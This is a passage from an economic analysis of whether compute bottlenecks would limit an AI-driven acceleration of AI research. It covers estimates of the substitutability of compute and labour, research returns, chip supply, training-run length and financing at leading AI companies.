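Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At 0 they are needed in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The usual formula is

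research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. In the invented example below, γ is 0.5, compute stays fixed and only labour grows. The table shows by how much research effort multiplies.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
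| 1 (borderline) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

At σ = 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double research effort. But with ten times the labour, research effort is only 2.4 times higher if the inputs are easy substitutes than if they are strong complements. A company might therefore not notice which case applied until it had far more AI labour.

If σ is above 1, the software loop accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates when r multiplied by labour's share of research exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a high r is not enough, because research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as efficiency improved, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

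### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and research compute. They measured how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

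Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per person when staff become twice as expensive relative to compute.

But larger models may need larger experiments. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research compute by its training compute to estimate how many experiments it could run at the scale of the leading models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding labour does not help without more experiments.

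A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose chips halve in price, wages stay the same and a company uses six times as much compute per employee. Such a large increase suggests that compute is a good substitute for labour. Now suppose that the compute used in leading training runs also grew tenfold. An experiment at that scale costs five times as much as before, and the company runs 0.6 times as many per employee. It cut experiments by only 40% after a fivefold price rise, which suggests that it can't easily do without them.

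Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The alternative version points to complements every time. The baseline estimate is less stable than it first appears, because changing the chip prices lowers it to slightly below 1.

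Neither version is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this fraction would matter little if the true fraction had stayed constant. But the alternative version uses the fraction to count experiments, so it assumes that the number of experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for training compute should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

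### Smaller tests and fewer wasted ones

The main reply to the sceptics is that most tests don't have to be full size. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of a full one, the compute for one full run is enough for 1,000 small ones. Small runs sometimes do predict larger ones, as OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 showed, but they can miss gains that appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found.

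In Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour and experiments are complements, shrinking the trials once only raises the ceiling, because a thousand small trials is still a fixed number. To keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs, so that trials could shrink to a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth. More efficient algorithms don't help in the alternative version of the model either. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also make the leading models more advanced, so the experiments have to become more advanced too.

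Better researchers can also waste fewer trials. If one trial in 20 now leads to an improvement and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many improvements. Better selection could increase the yield at most 20-fold, when every trial succeeds. After that large speedup, further acceleration would have to come from bigger improvements per trial.

Scarce chips might also limit the final training run, however well the experiments go. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, they suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that need large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and that they might look for other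 methods if compute stopped growing.

### What the correction does to research returns

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r show how much depends on compute. Their central values of 1.2 to 1.9, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, used the number of research papers as a measure of effort and were very uncertain. They also tried a mixture of staff and compute at OpenAI since 2022 as the measure of effort:

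r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, or 1.1 in natural-log terms. On the same scale, compute grew at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). The weights on compute and staff are their approximate shares of research spending.

All of these estimates describe labour and compute growing together. If only labour grows and σ is 1, r must be divided by three, because labour makes up only a third of the effort. The values based on papers then fall to about 0.4 to 0.6, and none of the estimates is high enough for acceleration.

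The uncorrected values of r may be too low because OpenAI also benefits from university research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r. However, the Jones model can overstate progress because it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it would predict any amount of progress in five minutes, even though no one could finish an experiment in that time.

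Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments would be more useful than more analysis of old data. They want to try the random compute budgets described earlier and to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If that share is large, they would be less confident of an explosion. Patel and Han's small training runs suggest that it is large, though AI may be able to supply some of the data.

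### Who gets the chips

A company can give experiments more compute without buying any chips, by taking it from customers, rollouts, internal AI agents or final training runs. The best public figures on how companies divide their research and development (R&D) compute come from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They combined an earlier estimate for OpenAI with the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies:

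| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The figures don't separate these uses. Spending on rollouts falls under both training and the rest, because a final reinforcement learning run counts as training and generating synthetic data does not. Denain and Wu also note that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

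Cancelling final training runs would free little compute for experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else. Serving customers uses much more compute than final runs do. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses to training models.

But taking chips from customers to run experiments costs revenue, and the cost rises as AI gets better. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an NVIDIA H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour and can do the work of about ten people at the level of GPT-5. If customers paid $5 an hour for each of those workers, an hour of experiments on the chip would cost a company $50 in lost sales. The revenue loop would fund more chips but also make each one more expensive to use for research.

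AI agents that do research also use compute that their proposed experiments need. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' use at the prices customers pay. If internal agents took 1% of a company's compute, and that amount doubled every month while the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, they would need all of it within eight months. Growth that fast has to slow down soon, unless the agents start to need much less compute for the same work.

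### The length of a training run

A company can reassign chips quickly, but as Epoch AI points out, it has to wait for a new training run even when it already knows the method. If a development cycle consists of three months of research and three of training, making research ten times as fast shortens the cycle from six months to 3.3, and even instant research would only shorten it to three.

Companies can partly offset this by working on several models at once. Todd points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Better tools and serving software can also help researchers without retraining a model.

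The length of training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake. It estimates that the trend will reach this limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

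Faster progress shortens the worthwhile length of a training run. In the simplest version of the calculation, that length is inversely proportional to the combined growth rate of chips, budgets and methods, so doubling the rate would cut it from nine months to four and a half. This would shorten the delay in the feedback loop, but each model would get only half as much compute from the same chips.

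### Chips, memory and power

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are weak signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

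*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. The amount of AI labour that a given amount of computing power can supply therefore grew about 1.8-fold, before counting any improvement in the models. This makes it more likely that AI research will run short of experiments before it runs short of researchers.

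High-bandwidth memory, which keeps AI processors supplied with data, is the tightest part of the chip supply chain, and Li and Bye (2026) treat it as the bottleneck on production in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply in 2025, and more than 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They can gain little more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth requires new production lines. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could still run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. If 1% of those agents did research, they would number at least 330,000.

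Power and planning permission can delay data centres more than chip production does, but they haven't stopped the largest from growing. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition is increasing. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled in three years. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $85 billion would build a little over two gigawatts of data centres, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

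### Whether revenue can keep up

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but that this still wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Todd observed that the price of compute, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. The same budget therefore bought about 23% less compute, both for research and for serving customers.

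Lenders have financed growth well ahead of sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Most of the loans had backing beyond Anthropic's promise to pay. Broadcom, a chip supplier, agreed to cover some losses on $30 billion, and Google gave similar support for data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on debt without that backing, which was also last in line for repayment. Money was available partly because suppliers with an interest in the expansion shared the risk, and a general slump in AI would hurt those suppliers too.

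Anthropic's revenue has since caught up with much of this. It passed $47 billion a year by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter. But that spending is growing fourfold a year, and three more years at that rate would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what the whole industry is investing now.

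Leading companies can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from a level already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

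The stock of chips would keep growing even after rapid growth in spending ended. Suppose the stock's total computing power has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, annual spending then stays flat, and each year's chips offer 30% more computing power per dollar than the previous year's. If no chips wore out, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

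### Which limits slow the loop and which could stop it

Training time, memory, power and money mostly slow the loop. Training time limits how often new models can help with research, and the other three limit how quickly the revenue loop can add chips. The limit that could stop the software loop from accelerating is a need for experiments that labour can't replace. It would have little effect while experiment compute was still growing quickly, as an extension of the invented example shows. In each row, AI labour grows 4.6-fold in a year:

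| Growth in experiment compute | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 3.5 times | 3.3 times |
| None | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 give almost the same result. This may be why METR found no obvious bottleneck for Anthropic over the next year, even though economists disagree about whether compute will be one. If compute stopped growing, the gap between the two cases would widen every year. At σ = 0.5, research effort could never exceed twice its starting level, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. At σ = 2, the software loop could still accelerate if the returns to research were high enough.
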